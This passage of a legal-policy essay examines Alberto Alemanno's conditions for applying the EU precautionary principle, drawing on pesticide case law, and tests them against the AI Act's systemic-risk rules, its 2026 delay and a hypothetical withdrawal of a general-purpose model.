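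The fipronil ruling gives Alemanno the legal authority he lacked when he called an examination of costs and benefits "settled case law", because a regulator that skips the examination can now lose in court. But the neonicotinoid ruling shows that a court may accept very little. The examination in that case was a few pages attached to an internal note and drew heavily on the manufacturers' own study. It fell well short of the impact assessment that Alemanno has argued for as a check on the Commission's rulemaking. The fipronil annulment also had little practical effect. According to Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions*, growers would notice no difference, because BASF had decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment.

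In *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (2017), Kenisha Garnett and David Parsons compared 15 pieces of EU legislation and court rulings on the severity of the possible harm, the standard of evidence and the kind of action taken. They found that legislators did not follow the Commission's guidance consistently. Courts did better, and tended to require plausible evidence of a hazard. This supports Alemanno's view that judges have done much to discipline the principle's use. However, fifteen cases are too few to show how common these patterns are, and the comparison did not focus on the checks he found missing in Gowan, such as the link between the assessment and the decision.

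### Whom stricter review would help

Pfizer, Gowan, Bayer, Syngenta and BASF were all companies trying to remove a restriction. Each additional step that courts require of regulators gives such companies another ground for seeking annulment, and they can pay for the studies and lawyers. People left exposed by a weak measure find it harder to sue, because EU law generally requires private challengers to be directly concerned. Stricter review could therefore make regulators more reluctant to impose restrictions without improving the care they take in deciding.

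In *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, the legal scholar Giulia Claudia Leonelli starts from the opposite case, in which someone complains that a measure protects too little. Leonelli places the principle within an approach to regulation based on which risks a society finds acceptable. On this view, a regulator may act on modest evidence because it has chosen a high level of protection, and a court that demands more scientific evidence overrules that political choice. The General Court takes a similar position when it lets the institutions decide at what point a risk becomes unacceptable.

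Leonelli still sees a role for courts. She treats precaution as a limit on the institutions' discretion, so a regulator can also break the law by doing too little. Sweden won such a case in 2007, when the General Court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat. The judges held that solid evidence raising reasonable doubts about a substance's safety justifies refusing approval. To approve such a substance with restrictions, the Commission must establish beyond reasonable doubt that the restrictions make its use safe enough to meet the legal criteria.

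The paraquat case weakens the worry about industry. Lenient review protects whatever the Commission decides, including a decision to leave a product on the market. In a dispute over the insecticide cypermethrin, described in Cuatrecasas' *Case Law*, the Commission relied on its wide discretion to defend renewing an approval, and cited the availability of alternatives and the socio-economic impact. Alemanno's proposed checks would apply equally to that decision. The unfairness comes more from who can bring a case than from how closely judges review the decision, so better access to the courts would address it more directly than deference does.

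Blaise, which the Court of Justice decided in October 2019, began after French activists damaged containers of glyphosate weedkiller and prosecutors charged them in the criminal court at Foix. The activists argued that the EU's pesticide rules were too weak. As *Fact or Fiction* recounts, the criminal court shared some of their doubts and asked the Court of Justice whether the regulation was compatible with the precautionary principle. Röttger-Wirtz (2020), in *Case C-616/17 Blaise and Others*, places the case in a line of litigation that followed the renewal of glyphosate's approval.

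The Court confirmed that the principle binds the EU legislature as well as the Commission, but it again looked only for a manifest error and upheld the regulation. It rejected the complaint that manufacturers supply the tests on their own products, but said that authorities must also consider other reliable and recent research and must not always give the manufacturer's studies the most weight. A challenger who thinks an approval is too lenient can check the file to see whether the authorities did this.

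## Applying his tests to new technologies and to AI

Alemanno expected the precautionary principle to spread to technologies that, unlike pesticides and food additives, lack test methods established over decades. In his 2013 Tokyo talk, he presented fracking and lab-grown meat as open cases and predicted that authorities would invoke the principle more often. He added that it should also guide private conduct, but he does not explain how in his slides.

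Meat grown from animal cells in a lab needs EU approval as a novel food, so EFSA assesses it before anyone may sell it. Fracking, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid to release gas or oil, needs no such EU-wide approval. By 2013 France had banned it, while Poland was encouraging companies to drill. AI models are closer to fracking because developers can put them on the EU market without prior approval.

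### What Alemanno has said about AI and digital law

Alemanno does not appear to have applied the precautionary principle to AI, so the analysis of the AI Act below extends his arguments rather than reporting his views. His comments on AI concern politics and power. Feltri (2026) interviewed him for the podcast *Alberto Alemanno* (30 November) about Europe's dependence on American technology, large technology companies' influence on policymaking and the possible rise of anti-AI parties. Alemanno suggested that Europe form alliances with countries in the same position, such as Canada, Japan and South Korea.

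He has written more about how the EU changes its laws. Since 2025 the Commission has proposed a series of "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws at once to reduce the burden on business. In Verfassungsblog's *The Omnibus Road to Constitutional Drift*, on 12 November 2025, he objected that none of that year's packages had undergone a proper impact assessment or full public consultation. The Commission had defended the omission in the first package, on corporate sustainability, by citing the urgency of competitiveness and its assessments of the original laws. Alemanno replied that these reasons could apply to almost any omnibus and so create a standing exemption. RegWatchEurope's *The omnibus for simplification process* confirms that the first six packages had no impact assessment. The accompanying papers mostly just estimated the savings for business.

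The Commission presented its digital package a week after his article. The Good Lobby (2025), a campaign group that Alemanno founded, criticised it in December, mainly for weakening the protection of personal data. In *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026), published on Verfassungsblog on 29 April, he listed digital rights among the areas where the omnibuses had reversed policy. He mainly criticised a Commission reform, published the day before, that lets officials shorten or skip impact assessments in urgent cases. One accepted ground for urgency is "political context", and the board that checks the quality of assessments is not allowed to review whether a case is urgent. Alemanno (2026) proposes binding criteria for such exceptions.

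Alemanno argues that a missing impact assessment may breach proportionality, because the Court of Justice requires the legislature to have had enough information to judge whether a measure was proportionate. He does not claim that it automatically makes a law invalid. He relies on the 2024 Mobility judgment, in which the Court annulled a rule that lorries must return to their home country every eight weeks. Parliament and the Council had added the rule to the Commission's proposal without an impact assessment, and they could not show that they had enough other information. Oliver Mader, commenting under Alemanno's article, pointed out that the same judgment allows the legislature to act without an assessment if it is in a "particular situation" and has enough information anyway.

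### The AI Act under his conditions

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products.

The Act does not mention the precautionary principle. Vargas and De Gregorio (2026), in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, write that EU digital policy of the past decade does not formally invoke it, though they see elements of it in the Act's bans and in its threshold for the largest models. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, does mention the principle, for risks that cannot yet be fully assessed from the available data. Its omission from the Act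 probably matters little where health or safety is at stake, because precaution is a general principle of EU law. It is less settled whether the principle also covers harm to privacy or equality.

**More than a hypothetical risk.** The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, but may argue that its model is an exception.

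The number of operations measures how much computation went into training a model, and nobody has shown that models become dangerous at a particular amount. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that a smaller model could pose a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure, while a larger one might pose none. Developers can also shift computation from training to use, which can make a model more capable without raising its training total. Carey concludes that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for not knowing what these models will do.

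The presumption would probably fail the test in Pfizer if it were the sole ground for a ban. But it only triggers testing and reporting, much as pesticide law does, and proportionality allows a mild measure on limited evidence. Carey's examples raise a more serious problem of consistency, because two equally capable models can fall on different sides of the threshold. He reports that about 25 models had passed the threshold by 2025, while 63 had reached a tenth of it by December 2024, so where the threshold is set greatly affects how many models it covers.

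Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, a standard close to the one in Pfizer. Restriction or withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate" under the Act. The more severe measures therefore have a vaguer test of evidence, and a court would have to decide how much evidence they need from general principles such as the conditions on Alemanno's list.

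**An independent assessment.** According to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), EU officials defend the Act by saying that it makes companies assess and mitigate risks under threat of fines or bans. Food and drug companies test their own products too, but Vargas and De Gregorio point out that public agencies examine the results before approving a product, whereas digital regulators mostly react to what companies disclose. Carey adds that developers helped write the code of practice that interprets their own duties. One draft moved risks to fundamental rights from the list that developers must consider to a list for "potential consideration".

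The Commission can investigate a model through its AI Office, which may demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A scientific panel can also alert the office to a risk. But because the office is part of the Commission, the same institution assesses the risk and decides what to do about it. The Act also does not require the Commission to obtain the panel's opinion before restricting a model. A developer could argue that the duty of consultation in Pfizer obliges the Commission to ask for it anyway.

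The Commission published an impact assessment with its original proposal in April 2021. Legislators added the rules on systemic risk during the negotiations, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The 2021 assessment therefore could not have covered the costs and benefits of those rules, and Parliament and the Council seem not to have published an assessment of their own. The situation resembles that of the lorry rule in the Mobility judgment, and Alemanno's point about the legislature's own amendments applies directly.

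The deadline for challenging the Act itself has passed, but a developer that sues over a later decision can still argue that the rules that decision is based on are invalid. It might still lose, because Parliament and the Council could answer that they had expert advice and that a technology which spread this fast was a "particular situation". Alemanno rejects tight political timetables as an excuse, but a sudden change in the technology is a better one.

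**Review as evidence changes.** The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. Six months after the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk, its developer can ask for a reassessment. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires yearly reviews of the bans and the list of high-risk uses.

Carey sees a weakness in this flexibility. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced existing models, so the standard moves whenever they improve, and developers cannot plan around it. He compares this to the EU's rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which let small fish escape to protect stocks. Scientists later doubted the policy because removing the large fish left a poorer genetic stock. Carey thinks the example shows how a law can fix in place a scientific view that later changes.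 It is also a good argument for the duty to review, since a threshold that nobody could alter would be worse. Revising the threshold does reduce legal certainty, as does any precautionary measure that is updated to follow the evidence.

### The 2026 delay

The digital package included amendments to the AI Act, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The amendments postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, by 16 months to December 2027. The deadline for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2028. Legislators also tightened the law by banning "nudifier" apps. According to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026), the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach remained in place.

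The amendments satisfied neither side. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gained time and left excessive demands on high-risk systems unchanged. The rights group Liberties says the amendments make it harder to protect people from invasive AI.

Alemanno's conditions apply to measures that protect people, and a delay takes protection away. But the paraquat ruling showed that an authority can also breach the precautionary principle by doing too little, and his argument about proportionality covers any law. The European Commission's one good reason for a delay was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. It carried out no separate impact assessment, saying that the changes were targeted and technical, but it did estimate that the whole digital package would save €1.2 billion a year in administrative costs.

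That figure leaves out the other side of the comparison, which includes job applicants whom faulty software wrongly rejects during the extra 16 months. Nobody could count them exactly, but the Commission could have estimated how many employers use such software and how often it makes mistakes. By the standard Alemanno applies to restrictions, the delay may be defensible, but its justification is incomplete.

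### A hypothetical withdrawal

Suppose the scientific panel commissions a trial in which 40 biology students plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. Of the 20 who use a general-purpose model, 12 produce a workable plan, compared with 7 of the 20 who use only a search engine. The gap could be due to chance. The developer's own trial, with 200 people, found no clear difference, but it tested an earlier version of the model. The Commission evaluates the current version, remains unsure, and tells the developer to withdraw it from the EU market until it has better safeguards. The developer asks the General Court to annul the decision.

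The Act calls such a measure a "request", so the developer would first have to show that it is binding. This should be easy, because the Commission can fine a company that ignores it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The judges would then review the decision itself.

| Question | Lenient review, as in Gowan | The review Alemanno wants |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk more than hypothetical? | The panel's trial is enough. | The trial may be enough, but the Commission must explain why it outweighs the larger one. |
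| Who assessed the risk? | The AI Office's evaluation is enough. | Independent experts must have seen both trials before the Commission decided. |
| Did anyone compare the options? | A short internal note may do. | The file must compare withdrawal with milder steps, such as filters or access for verified users only. |
| Is the measure consistent? | The judges may not look closely. | The Commission must say why equally capable models stay on sale. |
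| When does it end? | The possibility of a later review is enough. | The Commission must say what evidence would end the withdrawal and allow time to produce it. |

Under lenient review, the developer would probably lose. The trial is weak evidence, but the possible harm is grave, and the neonicotinoid ruling set a low standard of proof. The developer's best chance would be to show that the Commission had made no comparison at all, which is how BASF won the fipronil case.

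Stricter review might not change the result. The questions in the right-hand column do not require a judge to decide which trial is correct, and a careful Commission could answer them all in a few pages. If the Commission had not answered them, the court would annul the decision, and the Commission could adopt it again with proper reasons. In the meantime the model would be back on sale, which is a serious drawback if the panel's trial turns out to be correct.

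Timing may matter more than the standard of review. The General Court ruled on the neonicotinoid ban five years after the Commission imposed it, and developers often replace a leading AI model within a year. A developer that challenged the withdrawal of a model would probably have replaced that model before the court ruled, so the judgment would mostly affect how the Commission handled later models. The developer could ask the court to suspend the withdrawal in the meantime, but it would have to show serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges seldom accept lost sales as irreparable.

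The EU's AI Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union unlimited jurisdiction over fines on developers of general-purpose models, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase them. A developer could therefore get a fuller review of a €15 million fine than of a withdrawal that cost it far more.

### How far the comparison with chemicals holds

The hypothetical case suits Alemanno's approach because the feared harm is physical and a trial can measure part of it. Many of the harms that the AI Act addresses are different. Vargas and De Gregorio argue that EU digital law has moved from a scientific idea of risk to one built on constitutional values such as fundamental rights and democracy. Damage to democratic debate has no unit comparable to the micrograms per cubic metre used to measure a pollutant. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and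 colleagues, 2024) traces much of the difficulty to the ambiguity of the rights and values.

Alemanno's conditions depend on a division between risk assessment and risk management, but assessing an AI system can itself involve political choices. For example, an expert can measure how often recruitment software rejects qualified women and qualified men, but somebody must first decide whether fairness means equal error rates, equal hiring rates or something else. That is a political choice, so the expert's report contains a value judgement before any politician sees it.

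The contrast is smaller than Vargas and De Gregorio suggest, however. Toxicologists also make value judgements, and Alemanno's answer was to make them state their assumptions. An assessor of recruitment software can state which definition of fairness it used and how the result would change under another. Stating this does not settle who is right, but a court could check that the authority made the choice openly. It is much harder to see what a court could check if the Commission restricted a model because the model might weaken democracy.

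Another difficulty, Carey points out, is that the Act regulates models more heavily than the systems companies build from them. In the terms used for chemicals, a model's capabilities are closer to a hazard, while the risk depends on who uses the model, for what and with which safeguards. A product built on a powerful model may have little more than transparency duties unless it falls into a high-risk category. Löfstedt's complaint about hazard-based rules therefore has some merit here. Developers can reply that they do not control what their customers build, and regulators can reply that the model is the easiest place to intervene. Both replies are reasonable, but information about exposure is still missing.

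Waiting for that information is also risky. If a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can download and copy them, and a recall cannot bring the copies back. A withdrawal from sale is easier to undo, since the Commission can lift it as soon as new evidence arrives. Regulators are therefore justified in acting on weaker evidence before an irreversible release than they would need to act against a model that the developer runs on its own servers.

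Restriction also has drawbacks. European researchers may lose a useful tool, and users may switch to a more dangerous model with weaker safeguards. The dependence on American technology that Alemanno discussed with Feltri adds to these drawbacks, because a European company that loses access to an American model may have no equally good local one. An examination of costs and benefits should count all of these effects.

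Some of the risk arises before the Commission can restrict anything. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that recent incidents with AI agents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before commercial release. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so precaution at that stage depends mainly on the developer. Gulotta, in *The European Normative Response to the Data Society*, proposes that the precautionary principle inform the innovation process itself. This makes Alemanno's remark in Tokyo about private conduct somewhat more concrete. A developer could, for instance, have outsiders assess a model before its riskiest tests and write down in advance which results would make it stop.
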